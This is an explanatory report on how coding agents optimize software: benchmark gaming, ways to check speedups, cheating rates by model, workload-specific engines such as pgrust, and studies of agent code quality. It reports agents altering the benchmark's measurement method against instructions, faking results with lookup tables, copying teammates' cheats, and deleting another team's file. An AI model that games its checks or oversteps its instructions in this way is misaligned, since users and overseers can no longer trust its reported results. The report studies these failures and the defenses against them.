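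Finding such tricks used to take skilled engineers a lot of time. Faking FRE's result by hand would have required a good understanding of string matching, regex engines, vector instructions and compilers. Now it takes a few minutes of typing, and the user may not want a fake or know that they have one. Luu says he sees a bogus claim of this kind at least once a week, often from a project that has rewritten something in Rust or a startup looking for money. He used to examine most of the claims he came across, but there are now too many, so he assumes they are false in spirit unless he has some reason to think otherwise. He trusts the pgrust database, for instance, because he knows Michael Malis.

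People who run agents sometimes inflate the numbers too. kiankyars (2026) announced that two agents had built a regex engine in about 1,273 sessions. When a reader asked about the figure, he said that only 14 of those sessions had run without hitting a usage limit, and that he had put the larger number in the title "so that it would be flashier".

### Wrong numbers without any cheating

A benchmark can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu critiques a popular table of how long basic computer operations take. The table lists 20 nanoseconds for reading from a random place in memory. His friend Jamie Brandon expected a figure closer to 100, so he checked the code.

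The benchmark reads from a list of random locations and divides the total time by the number of reads. The list is prepared in advance, so no read depends on the result of the one before it, and a modern processor starts several at once. If each read takes 100 nanoseconds and five are always under way, one finishes every 20 nanoseconds. The benchmark therefore measures how often reads finish, but the table presents the figure as latency, the time a single read takes. A latency benchmark has to make each read supply the location of the next, so that the processor must wait for one to finish before starting another.

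The table also gives 8 GiB per second for reading a disk in order. That benchmark reads a file once from the disk and then repeatedly from the operating system's copy in memory. Luu says he knows very little about disks, but he looked up the machine and found that its eight disks can't reach the published speed. Together they can deliver at most 5,000 MiB per second, or about 4.9 GiB.

An agent that optimized a program against either of these numbers could work honestly and still fail to make the program faster. Luu warns that even a real improvement is hard to recognize with a test setup that a model wrote without much care.

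Chance is another source of error. In the WebAssembly experiment from July, the average speedup of 1% had a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points (the standard deviation of 7.5 divided by the square root of 50), so fifty runs weren't enough to show that the agent sped up the code on average. Luu was using these tests to evaluate "caveman mode", which makes an agent write tersely to save money. His analysis gave a 96% probability that the mode led to faster code on the first task, but only 17% on a second optimization task. Someone who tried only one task could have concluded either that the mode led to faster code or that it didn't, depending on the task.

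Trying many changes and keeping the best makes this worse. Suppose that timing a program has a random error of 2%, and an agent tries 100 changes that don't affect its speed, timing each one once. The best will appear about 5% faster. Many of the small optimizations that Luu now considers worthwhile are no bigger than that. Timing the best change again and discarding its first result removes the bias.

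### How to check a speedup

People optimizing their own software already have a working program, so they can compare the new version with the old one on the inputs it normally gets. Luu didn't have that advantage with FRE, which started from nothing and whose target was a public score against a rival. The checks below are therefore often less work for an ordinary team than they were for him. Luu says preventing overfitting ranges from very easy to a bit difficult, depending on the context.

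**A claimed speedup is easier to trust if the agent can't change how it is measured.** Luu told the agent to leave rebar's method alone, but the agent disobeyed. He later repaired the interface but didn't try locking it. Newer benchmarks generally do protect the measurement from the agent. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for AI chips, requires that the evaluator control the timing, that the submitted code do the work itself on the intended chip, and that the output of every case be checked. The testing software in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) rejects any program that alters the timing functions, the reference program or the evaluation code, and calculates the speedup only from valid attempts. A small team can get much of this protection by running the benchmark from a copy that the agent can't edit.

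**One check is to compare the program's outputs with those of a trusted program.** For a regex engine, this would mean generating random patterns and texts, running both FRE and the Rust crate on them, and comparing every match. A lookup table would fail because it wouldn't contain the random inputs. Luu doesn't describe doing this for FRE, though he strongly advocates random testing. At Centaur, about 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, and about 80% of those machines were generating new tests. He warns that the random testers that models write by default miss all kinds of basic cases. Comparing outputs also wouldn't have caught the engine that counted matches without reading the text, since its answer was right. Timing the engine on longer texts would catch it. If the text becomes ten times longer and the search takes no more time, the engine probably isn't searching it.

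**Hiding some of the tests** from the agent is the check Luu tested most directly, and it exposed the overfitting immediately. But hidden tests become less useful with repeated use. If the agent sees its score on them after every change and keeps the changes that raise it, it can overfit to them too. A team that expects to check often therefore needs fresh tests. It can make some by altering the old ones in ways that shouldn't matter, such as replacing each letter with another in both the pattern and the text. Some legitimately fast engines look for rare letters first, so the time may change a little, but a large slowdown suggests that the engine recognizes the original test.

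It also helps to investigate speedups that look too good. Luu did, and a few minutes' work turned up the altered interface and the later cheats, though a beginner might not have thought to look. Comparing a result with the limits of the hardware takes less experience, and it is enough to expose both the impossible disk speed and the reported server speed of 118 million tokens per second.

A second agent can do some of the checking. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) first used a fairer baseline and hidden tests to remove false speedups in kernels, then had two models inspect the 453 that remained. The audit confirmed six more cheats, or 1.3%. Luu finds that models' verdicts on performance claims in general correlate with his own but are often quite wrong. A single verdict is also noisy. When Luu had a model grade the same coding solutions ten times for good taste, its verdict differed from the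 official one 23% of the time. Good taste is a vaguer criterion than whether a program cheats, but asking a model more than once adds little expense.

One way to check a claimed speedup is to measure what the user will experience. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the software that would use it and times how long the language model takes to produce a complete answer, which includes delays that a narrower timer can miss. Luu did something similar when he put FRE inside ripgrep and tested it on searches from his own history.

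With real inputs, the difference between optimizing and cheating depends partly on the goal. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), some agents worked out how the benchmark would run a program and rewrote the program to fit, which produced speedups far larger than any that survived an audit. Engineers do much the same thing legitimately when they profile a program and tune it for its usual workload. The proposed test is whether the speedup remains when equivalent inputs replace the ones in the benchmark. A tool used only to search one company's logs can pass that test with new logs and still be useless for anything else, which isn't a problem for its owner.

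Luu had the cheats removed from FRE and let the agent carry on, and it soon claimed another lead. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents copy cheats they see in a shared record of their teammates' work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. That is a reason to delete a cheat from the logs as well as the code before the next agent starts, though Vaid didn't test this.

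### Do newer models cheat less?

The best agents can be trusted, at least on general tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary agent work, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates for several models and adds that each scenario ran five times.

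| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 suggests quick progress within one model family. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be explained by sampling error, so the choice of model clearly matters.

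These rates may not apply to work on speed. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly enough to include an agent that had to free up disk space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates from SOL-ExecBench do concern speed, but they date from March 2026, well before GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Such rates can also be too low, since they count only detected cheating. For that reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the figures on cheating in cybersecurity tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in coding tasks, so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

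Even a very low rate of cheating makes a cheat likely over a long optimization run. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is 55%. At 4.1%, it is over 98%. Independence is a generous simplification, but the loop keeps whichever attempt scores highest, and a cheat often scores highest. An agent that never cheated could also have produced the tenfold slowdown on ripgrep's tests by overfitting.

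## What is gained by fitting a program to one user's workload?

Workload-specific optimization means tuning a program to the inputs that one user or customer gives it. For example, fitting a regex engine closely to a benchmark is fine if the benchmark consists of one person's searches and only that person will use the engine.

Replying to Luu, Marc Brooker predicted custom software fitted to a particular workload rather than a class of workloads. Databases have long specialized by class, with some built for many small transactions and others for large reports. Brooker meant a program built for one customer's reports. He expected this to bring "all kinds of fun risks and opportunities" and said it reminded him of the Fourier transform library FFTW.

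FFTW is a free library, first released in the 1990s, that computes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. It can break a transform of 1,024 samples into two transforms of 512 or four of 256, and then break each of those down further. Every way of splitting gives the same answer apart from rounding, but the fastest one depends on the processor and is hard to predict. FFTW therefore times several on the machine at hand and saves the fastest as a "plan" for later transforms of that size. Planning can take far longer than one transform, so it saves time only in programs that repeat the same transform many times.

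FFTW builds its plans from pieces its developers already know are correct. An agent can write new pieces, so it can specialize further, but somebody has to check them.

Before agents, only very large projects had custom components, such as the compilers in Bing's index. A search engine has to compile and run each query quickly, and the best balance between compile time and run time differs across parts of the index. Luu recalls that each of these parts therefore had its own compiler, where a normal project might have used an interpreter.

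### Switching matchers in the middle of a search

Luu first tried fitting ripgrep to one class of workload, long searches. FRE's ahead-of-time compiler can take several seconds to compile one pattern, but on ripgrep's tests the compiled code was faster than the Rust crate in repeated searches when compile time wasn't counted. So he had an agent change ripgrep to start an ordinary search while a second thread compiled the pattern, then switch to the machine code once it was ready. JavaScript engines in web browsers do something similar.

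Suppose that a search would take T seconds with the normal matcher, that compiling takes c seconds, and that the compiled matcher is k times as fast. If T is longer than c, the whole search takes

c + (T − c)/k

With illustrative values of c = 5 and k = 3, a one-minute search drops to 23 seconds and a six-second search to 5.3. A four-second search finishes before the compiler does, and may get slower because the compiler uses a thread that could have been searching. Luu accepted that because he cares much more about searches that run for many seconds or minutes.

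The agent tested the change on real searches from his Codex history. A few long, very simple searches ran 2 to 4 times as fast. Most searches were more complex, and the gain on representative holdout queries was about 7%, or roughly four seconds off a one-minute search.

The 7% gain covers only the queries for which compilation should be switched on. For many complex patterns, FRE's compiled code is slower because its compiler falls back on a naive algorithm where the Rust crate uses a clever one. The average gain over all of Luu's searches must therefore be smaller. A finished version would also need a reliable way to decide when to compile. Still, the experiment took Luu only a few minutes of typing, and he thinks making the same changes to ripgrep would have taken a person a fair amount of work.

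### What a month of searches looks like

An optimizer needs some regularity to exploit. Luu published statistics on about a month of Codex's ripgrep searches on one laptop.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Median pattern length | 55 characters |
| 90th percentile of pattern length | 119 characters |
| 99th percentile of search time | almost 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile of search time | almost 10 minutes |
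| Longest search | nearly 2 hours |
| Patterns that occurred only once | about 94% |
| Searches with a pattern in plain ASCII characters | 99.9% |
| Searched files that contained other characters | about 55% |

The slow searches probably account for most of the waiting. Out of 1,000 searches, the slowest ten would take at least about 19 minutes in total. If the other 990 averaged half a second, they would take about eight minutes. So an optimization that only helps long searches can be worth having.

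Saving compiled patterns for reuse looks less promising, because few patterns are repeated. A tuned engine instead has to get faster at the kinds of pattern that agents write. The longest of these are mostly lists of function or test names, which people seldom type into a search. An engine could also drop features its user never needs, as the Postgres developer Peter Geoghegan pointed out to Luu.

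Some strange habits in a workload offer little room for speedup. In one search for the compiler warnings from line 1300 onwards of a file, Codex wrote out 87 alternatives, from 13[0-9] to 99[0-9], to match the line numbers. Luu found a much shorter equivalent, but it ran only very slightly faster.

### Tuning on old searches

In the experiment closest to Brooker's prediction, Luu gave an agent a set of his past searches and had it tune FRE's ordinary engine, without the background compiler. Launching the experiment took him about two minutes. After one pass, the tuned engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on a held-out set of later searches, and the agent was still improving it when he published.

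Testing on later searches makes sense because a tuned program is always used on searches that come after the tuning. It also avoids Luu's earlier trouble finding a fair test for FRE, since his own search history is a fair test of an engine for his own use. His agents add to that history every day.

It is less clear how much the tuning achieved, because Luu gives no figure for FRE on his searches before tuning. FRE had been 2.4 times slower than the Rust crate on ripgrep's tests. If it was also that far behind on Luu's searches, matching the crate was a big improvement, but it may have been nearly as fast already. He also gives no margin of error, which matters for a difference as small as 2%. He describes these optimizations as fairly superficial, since he had given only short instructions, and thinks an agent would probably have done better by modifying ripgrep directly.

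By October, Luu was describing FRE as an engine that can be tweaked to beat other general-purpose libraries on any particular workload he cares about. He gave no new measurements to support this claim.

One reason Luu worked on search speed was that OpenAI planned to run its best models on much faster chips made by Cerebras. He looked at what would slow his agents down if the model were 10 to 100 times faster, which included ripgrep, compiling Rust and filesystem operations. Suppose an agent spends 90 seconds generating text and 10 seconds waiting for searches. Doubling the speed of search saves 5% of the total time. If the model becomes ten times faster, the same improvement saves 26%.

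### Why an index would win

Both experiments speed up the reading of files, but an index would let the search skip most of them. A common kind of text index records which files contain each three-character sequence. To find `getQuadrant`, the search looks up "get", "etQ", "tQu" and so on, and reads only the files that contain them all. If those files hold 1% of the data, the index speeds up the search much more than any plausible tuning of the matcher could.

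Luu's statistics also support using an index. An index helps even though patterns seldom repeat, and long function names let it rule out most files. He also found that agents tend to search the same files again soon, so indexing a file would speed up more than one search. An index can't help when ripgrep filters the output of another program, as it did in the search for line numbers, but those aren't the searches that take two hours.

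Luu concedes all this, and calls the compiler "arguably a silly thing to do". The indexers he had seen seemed to cover only code directories, while his worst delays came when Codex searched huge temporary directories full of generated files and then moved on to the whole machine. He would want an index of the entire disk that keeps up as new text constantly arrives, which is what BitFunnel was designed for. For his own use, he decided a somewhat faster ripgrep and any off-the-shelf index would do. An agent asked to make the matcher faster will work on the matcher, and in this case it took a person who had built a search index to see that this was the wrong thing to work on.

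### Databases built for a fixed set of queries

Ripgrep was already very fast, so there was little to gain. A general-purpose database leaves more room for improvement because it has to handle any table and any query. In *Bespoke OLAP*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a new analytical engine for each of two benchmark workloads. The agent received the data and the query templates, such as a sales report with the dates left blank. It planned how to store the data and wrote code for each query. It then filled in the templates with many different values, checked the answers against those from the database DuckDB, and optimized the engine.

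On one core, the engine for TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, finished in 4.4 seconds, while DuckDB took 49.2. The engine for the other workload, CEB, was 45 times as fast as DuckDB. The speedups over Umbra, a research database that compiles its queries, were smaller. The new engines were 7 and 10 times as fast as Umbra on one core, but on CEB the speedup was only 1.9 times when all the systems used many threads.

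Much of the gain came from how the data was stored. With a plain layout, the optimized TPC-H engine was 5 times as fast as DuckDB, and with a layout fitted to the queries it was 12 times as fast. For instance, the agent sorted the order lines by shipping date, because most of the queries select a range of dates, and stored each discounted price so that no query had to calculate it.

Wehrstein and colleagues write that such an engine costs a few dollars and takes minutes to hours to build, but in their own measurements it cost $276 for TPC-H and $303 for CEB, and took 10 to 30 hours. If the machine costs $1 an hour, the engine saves about 1.2 cents each time it runs the TPC-H workload, so it needs some 22,000 runs to repay its cost. That takes 15 days for a company that runs the queries every minute and 61 years for one that runs them every night, though the engine may be worth its cost sooner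 if somebody is waiting for the answers.

The engines also do much less than a database. *SpecDB* (2026) points out that they don't parse SQL, the usual query language, and that they leave out crash recovery, replication and any control over simultaneous changes. A general-purpose database has to run behind them to handle everything else.

### pgrust

With pgrust, Michael Malis and Jason Seibel are trying to get this kind of speed without giving up generality. They are using AI to rewrite Postgres, a widely used free database, in Rust. According to Malis's blog, malisper.me, the rewrite took four attempts and $100,000.

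In *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* (malisper.me), Malis uses a query that adds up 500 million numbers to explain the speed problem. Postgres took about 20 seconds, while a simple loop in Rust took 0.36 seconds. Postgres is slower partly because it executes a query as a chain of general steps, each of which fetches one row at a time from the step before. A miniature engine built this way took 1.3 seconds, and passing rows in batches of 1,024 cut that to 0.48. Merging the steps into code for this exact query matched the loop's speed, but Malis calls that cheating because it works only if the programmer knows the query in advance. A JIT compiler generates the merged code when a query arrives, so the method can work for every query.

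In *How AI Changes the Economics of JIT Compilers*, on malisper.me, Malis argues that JIT compilers are rare because they were too hard to write, since a fast one required knowledge of assembly. He says that no production-ready database has its own, and that databases instead rely on general compilers that are slow to start. That is a slight overstatement, because Umbra can generate machine code directly, though it began as a research system. Malis had never written assembly, but with an agent's help he built a toy regex compiler whose output ran 12 to 20 times as fast as an interpreter and about as fast as handwritten code for the same pattern.

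The toy supports his point that writing the code used to be a real obstacle. It is weaker evidence about the work that follows. Someone has to adapt a JIT compiler to each family of processors, and a mistake in it can silently give wrong answers.

Malis used workload-specific programs as a target for the latest query engine, Gravity. *Programming at Light Speed* (Malis, 2026) reports that Claude wrote a separate, heavily optimized Rust program for each of a collection of queries. These ran roughly 4 times as fast as analytical databases such as ClickHouse. The developers then looked through the programs for optimizations that a general compiler could apply, aiming to get within 20% of their speed on any query. Where they succeed, a customer has little to gain from a custom program for each query. But Claude's programs all read pgrust's existing file format, so they don't show how much a customer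 could gain from a custom storage layout. In the TPC-H engine, a custom layout improved speed by more than a factor of two.

Version 0.2 of pgrust, released in the summer of 2026, was 30% faster than Postgres on transactions and 300 times as fast on ClickBench, the analytical benchmark that ClickHouse's makers designed. The factor of 300 is less impressive than it looks, because Postgres was not built for analytical queries. pgrust was also 18.5% ahead of ClickHouse, which was built for them. By October, *pgrust v0.4-beta* (Malis, 2026) put the lead over ClickHouse at as much as 3 times. ClickBench's queries are public, and the query Malis uses to explain Gravity runs on the same table of web visits, so results on customers' own queries would be stronger evidence.

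Malis told Luu that optimizations are now easy enough that he could look at a customer's workload and add them as needed. So far this is a plan. Luu thinks companies like Amazon should pilot the same idea with a few customers before working out how to offer it to all of them.

The testing has already helped people who will never run pgrust. Its developers treat Postgres's behavior as the standard, so they have to investigate every difference, and sometimes the bug is in Postgres. Luu lists five reports, including one on wrong results from JSON queries, one on an overflow in the money type and one on several memory errors. *BUG #19597* (Malis, 2026) reports that a function that sorts points into four quadrants could reach a line its programmers had marked as impossible. The function allows a small tolerance when it compares coordinates, and near certain powers of two a point could fail the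 tests for all four quadrants. *Fix reachable "impossible case" in SP-GiST quad tree* (Tiwari, 2026) proposes a ten-line patch that falls back on exact comparison.

Pgrust is still experimental. Malis thanks three early users but tells people to keep standard Postgres as the source of truth for any data they must not lose. On small machines or with very large queries, version 0.4-beta may run slowly or refuse a query to avoid running out of memory.

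### When the workload changes

A program fitted to last month's inputs may be slow or wrong on next month's. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The stores beat the best existing ones on all 18 workloads tested, by up to 4.6 times, at a median cost of $63 each. On a recording of real traffic from Meta, one store became much faster because the agent had removed the hash function, the calculation that normally decides where each key goes. The keys were whole numbers with few gaps, so the key itself could serve as the location. With text keys, or even new numbers arriving later, entries would have collided and the store would have returned wrong data without warning.

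Liu and colleagues treat this as a hack if nobody has promised that the keys will look like that, and as legitimate specialization if the customer writes it into the specification. Luu's searches have a milder form of the problem. Many of the longest patterns list functions in FRE itself, so an engine tuned on that month may suit him less well once he moves to another project.

The safest remedy is to keep the general program and check each input. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) sets this out formally. Let f be the original function, g the specialized one and P a test for the inputs that g can handle. The agent proves that g(x) = f(x) whenever P(x) is true, and the program then runs

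h(x) = g(x) if P(x), and f(x) otherwise

This h always gives the original answer, however the workload changes, but it has to run P on every call. If P takes 1 microsecond, g takes 20 and f takes 100, and 95% of inputs pass P, the average call takes 25 microseconds and the program is 4 times as fast as the original. If the workload shifts so that only half pass, it is still 1.6 times as fast. If none pass, it is 1% slower. In practice most teams will have tests rather than a proof, so an error in g can still make h return wrong answers.

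A company can also rebuild its engine when its workload changes. Wehrstein and colleagues suggest that it could do this as often as every night. Generating the TPC-H engine costs $276 and the machine costs $1 an hour, so a nightly rebuild would pay for itself only if the engine completed about 22,000 runs a day. At 4.4 seconds each, those runs would take 27 hours. Occasional rebuilds are much easier to justify, and they will get cheaper as models do.

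Having many versions creates extra work. A vendor that builds a separate engine for each of a thousand customers has to put every security fix into a thousand programs, and a bug that one customer reports may not exist in anyone else's copy. *VibeServe* (2026), which had agents build custom servers for language models, didn't measure how hard those servers were to maintain. They did best in five unusual settings, two of which no standard server could handle. In standard settings, they only matched vLLM, a popular server that many engineers have already optimized.

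Luu is his only customer, so he avoids most of this, but he still has to maintain a modified ripgrep. Suppose his agents spend an hour a day waiting for searches. A 2% gain saves 72 seconds a day, or about five hours over a year of 250 working days, and nearly all of that is the agents' time rather than his. An afternoon spent fixing the modified version after a ripgrep update would cancel most of that saving.

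## Do coding agents write slow code, and how well do they speed up existing code?

Luu and Malis chose their own targets and judged their own results. Other researchers have measured AI-written and AI-optimized code on hundreds of tasks at a time. Their studies bear on both sides of the dispute in the tweet: critics' complaints about the code models write when nobody mentions speed, and the prediction about what models can do when asked for it. A model could easily write slow code by default and still be good at making code fast when asked.

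### Code that nobody asked to be fast

The standard test gives a model a self-contained programming puzzle, runs its solution, and compares the time with that of a fast human solution. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and repeats some of the measurements on newer models. On EffiBench, an early test of this kind, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long as the human ones. *EffiBench-X* (2025) extended the comparison to 26 models and six programming languages. The best model, Qwen3-32B, reached about 62% of human efficiency.

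Little had changed by October 2026. In Kadam's tests on EffiBench-X, three open-weight models scored between 57% and 62% of the human expert on running time, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48%. The low score for Opus may not mean much, because on EvalPerf, which avoids timing noise by counting processor instructions, it scored 78, in the same range as the other three (73 to 79). Across thirteen current models, the more capable ones wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not faster code.

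These tests are demanding because they compare AI-written code with a fast human solution to a puzzle with a known answer. The average programmer's first attempt would presumably fall short too. Studies of energy use, which depends heavily on running time, have had broadly similar results. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 18 such studies, but only nine compared AI-written code directly with human code. Eight of those found that the AI-written code was no more energy-efficient, and one had mixed results. In one of the eight, the models beat the human baseline in 11 of 192 responses.

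Telling a model to write good code doesn't fix this. Kadam tried a prompt that named the desired qualities, including efficiency. When given a single attempt, all four models scored lower on EvalPerf, by 0.2 to 5.7 points. Kadam also tested published techniques for making models write faster code. In about half the cases, they improved the measured time without reducing the number of CPU instructions. Better use of memory can have that effect, but so can noise in the timing measurements.

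The puzzle scores come from models that answered in one attempt, without timing their programs. Luu's agents could time their code, change it and time it again, so the scores are poor evidence about them. The scores are more relevant to agent-written code that people accept because it works.

Puzzles also can't show what happens to a program that runs for days. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) put AI-written services under sustained load and tracked their memory use, response time and throughput. The services showed signs of gradual degradation, but so did human-written programs for similar jobs. The comparison was only exploratory, so it can't rule out a difference, but it gives no evidence that AI-written services degrade differently.

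### Cantrill on laziness

In April 2026, the systems engineer Bryan Cantrill argued in his essay *The peril of laziness lost* that language models "inherently lack the virtue of laziness" (quoted in Willison 2026). People have limited time, so they design simple abstractions to avoid working with clumsy ones. Models have no such reason to avoid extra work, now or later. If nobody checks them, Cantrill expects models to keep adding to "a layercake of garbage", making systems larger but not better.

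The closest test of this is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. It gives them 36 projects that grow in stages, 196 stages in all. In one project, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds other languages, then adds searches based on the structure of the code. Agents never see the tests and are not told how to organize the program.

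One measure of the result is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

A set of 137 rules defines the wasteful patterns, such as rebuilding a list by hand where a filter would do. The other measure, structural erosion, gives each function a weight equal to its number of independent paths times the square root of its length. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. It rises when an agent keeps adding new cases to the same few functions, which is roughly what Cantrill means by a lack of crisp abstractions.

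The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the runs, and it grew 6.6 times as fast per stage as in the human projects. Prompts that asked for clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to 35%, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate as without them.

Other studies find the same habits. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that model-written patches are getting longer. Two AI judges reviewed patches that solved their task but were longer than the human-written ones. They attributed the extra length to needlessly wordy code in around 60% of cases and to changes beyond the request in 50–65%. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes agents that solve successive tasks correctly but reimplement code the project already has.

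So Cantrill is right about the direction, at least for agents working alone. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests, the standard prompt asked only for a working solution, and no human reviewed the code between stages. Results from projects with reviewers are less one-sided. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for 90 days after merging. Five commercial agents wrote 33,596 of them, and people in the same projects wrote the rest. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the humans.

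The word "inherently" is harder to defend, because verbosity varies so much between models that it seems to be something training can change. OpenAI's models went from a verbosity of 0.50 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's went from 0.43 with Opus 4.5 to 0.48 with Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was still well above the human figure, which the 2.3-fold gap implies is about 0.19.

Code can also be long without being slow, and none of these studies of size timed the programs. An unnecessary intermediate variable adds a line but usually almost no running time. Duplicated code mostly causes problems later, when someone speeds up one copy of a function and the program keeps using the other. Size affects speed more directly on a web page, because the user has to download the code before it can run. Cantrill's argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect that AI-written systems will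 be harder to speed up, and less a reason to expect that they will start out slow.

### How to test an agent on a real codebase

Coding puzzles are only a few dozen lines long, so to test whether agents can speed up real software, researchers search the history of well-known projects for changes that made the program faster. They give an agent the code from before the change, along with a task that runs slowly, and compare the agent's speedup with that of the expert who made the original change.

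In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) built 102 tasks this way from ten codebases. Most come from NumPy and pandas, the main Python libraries for numerical work and data analysis. About 60% require changes to code in languages other than Python, usually C or C++. The agent gets the code, instructions for building it, and one performance test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, says in *GSO*, its description of the benchmark, that the prompt also tells the agent to make general improvements and not to tune for the specific inputs in the test.

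The evaluators then run the task's full set of performance tests. If aᵢ is the time that the agent's version takes on test i, and hᵢ is the time that the expert's version takes, the agent's score on the task is

S = n / (a₁/h₁ + a₂/h₂ + … + aₙ/hₙ)

The agent succeeds if its code still gives the right answers and S is at least 0.95. S is a harmonic mean, which is much harder to inflate than the geometric mean Luu used. If an agent makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, the geometric mean is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2.

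*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 140 tasks taken from about 100,000 pull requests. Agents have an easier start here because the prompt lists the functions to speed up. The score is the average reduction in running time, counting only the part that is statistically reliable. The experts scored 10.85%.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set, with 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. The agent receives only the code and a slow workload, and has to work out where the time goes and which of the project's tests it might break. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's.

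| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Best result in the original paper | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | Under 5% (Claude 4) | 44% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Average reduction in running time (expert: 10.85%) | 2.26% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3.1% (MiniMax M2.1) |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Agent's speedup relative to the expert's (expert: 1) | 0.225 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.348 (MiniMax M3) |

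The later GSO result comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a collection of results for each model and task. The other two come from the *SWE-Perf* and *SWE-fficiency* pages on LLM Stats, a site that gathers published scores. Each page lists only one model, so they provide little evidence of what the strongest models could do.

A fourth benchmark, AlgoTune, compares the agent's code with the version in a popular library like SciPy, not with an expert's patch. According to Epoch AI, it has 154 tasks, such as compressing a file or factoring a matrix. The agent can edit, run and profile its code until it has used up a fixed budget, and the score is the harmonic mean of the speedups. A library has to work for every caller, so code written for one task has some of the same advantages as the custom databases.

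Scores on all of these benchmarks also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its attempts, so a low score may be partly due to the harness. On SWE-Perf, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced running time by 0.41% in one harness and by 2.26% in another.

### Why half the wins can make a score of 0.15

Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup on average. Their breakdown of outcomes gives a very different impression from that average, which makes it sound as though a typical agent achieves less than a quarter of the expert speedup.

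| Outcome | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the project's tests | 11% | 9% |
| Slower than before | 3% | 1% |
| Faster than before, but slower than the expert's version | 34% | 47% |
| Faster than the expert's version | 52% | 43% |
| Overall score | 0.148 | 0.225 |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half the tasks and still scored 0.148, because this benchmark also uses a harmonic mean to combine the tasks. With r₁ to rₙ as the ratios of the agent's speedup to the expert's, the score is

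n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

A very small ratio adds a large term to the sum. The largest expert speedup in the collection is about 249,000 times. An agent that changes nothing on that task gets the minimum ratio of 0.001, which adds 1,000 to the sum. If it matched the expert's speedup on each of the other 497 tasks, its overall score would be 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

The score thus mostly measures how often agents miss huge speedups. Luu claims only that a non-specialist can get decent performance, and the share of workloads that agents sped up is more relevant to that claim. GPT-5.2 made 86% of the workloads faster without breaking the tests, and Opus 4.5 made 90% faster.

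Even those figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because "faster" includes small gains and the agents could see the workload that determined their score. Ma and colleagues found patches that relied on the exact shape of the test data and would have lost their speedup if the input had changed slightly. GSO, which runs further tests, rejects many patches like that.

### What agents got wrong in 2025

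In SWE-fficiency, agents lost the most speedup by editing the wrong functions. More than 68% of the experts' speedup came from functions the agents never edited, even though agent and expert changed the same file more than half the time.

In one pandas task, for example, comparing two columns was slow because the library converted its compact internal data into ordinary Python objects and back. The expert removed the conversion, which made the workload run 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made it 2.3 times as fast. On another task, converting a pandas column into a dictionary, GPT-5 mini found a simple change that made the code 1.98 times as fast, compared with 1.38 times for the expert's change.

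Agents in these experiments favored caches, early exits and special cases, while experts more often reduced the work needed for each item of data. The agents also tended to stop at the first measurable gain. When they fell short of the expert, they had typically taken 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed.

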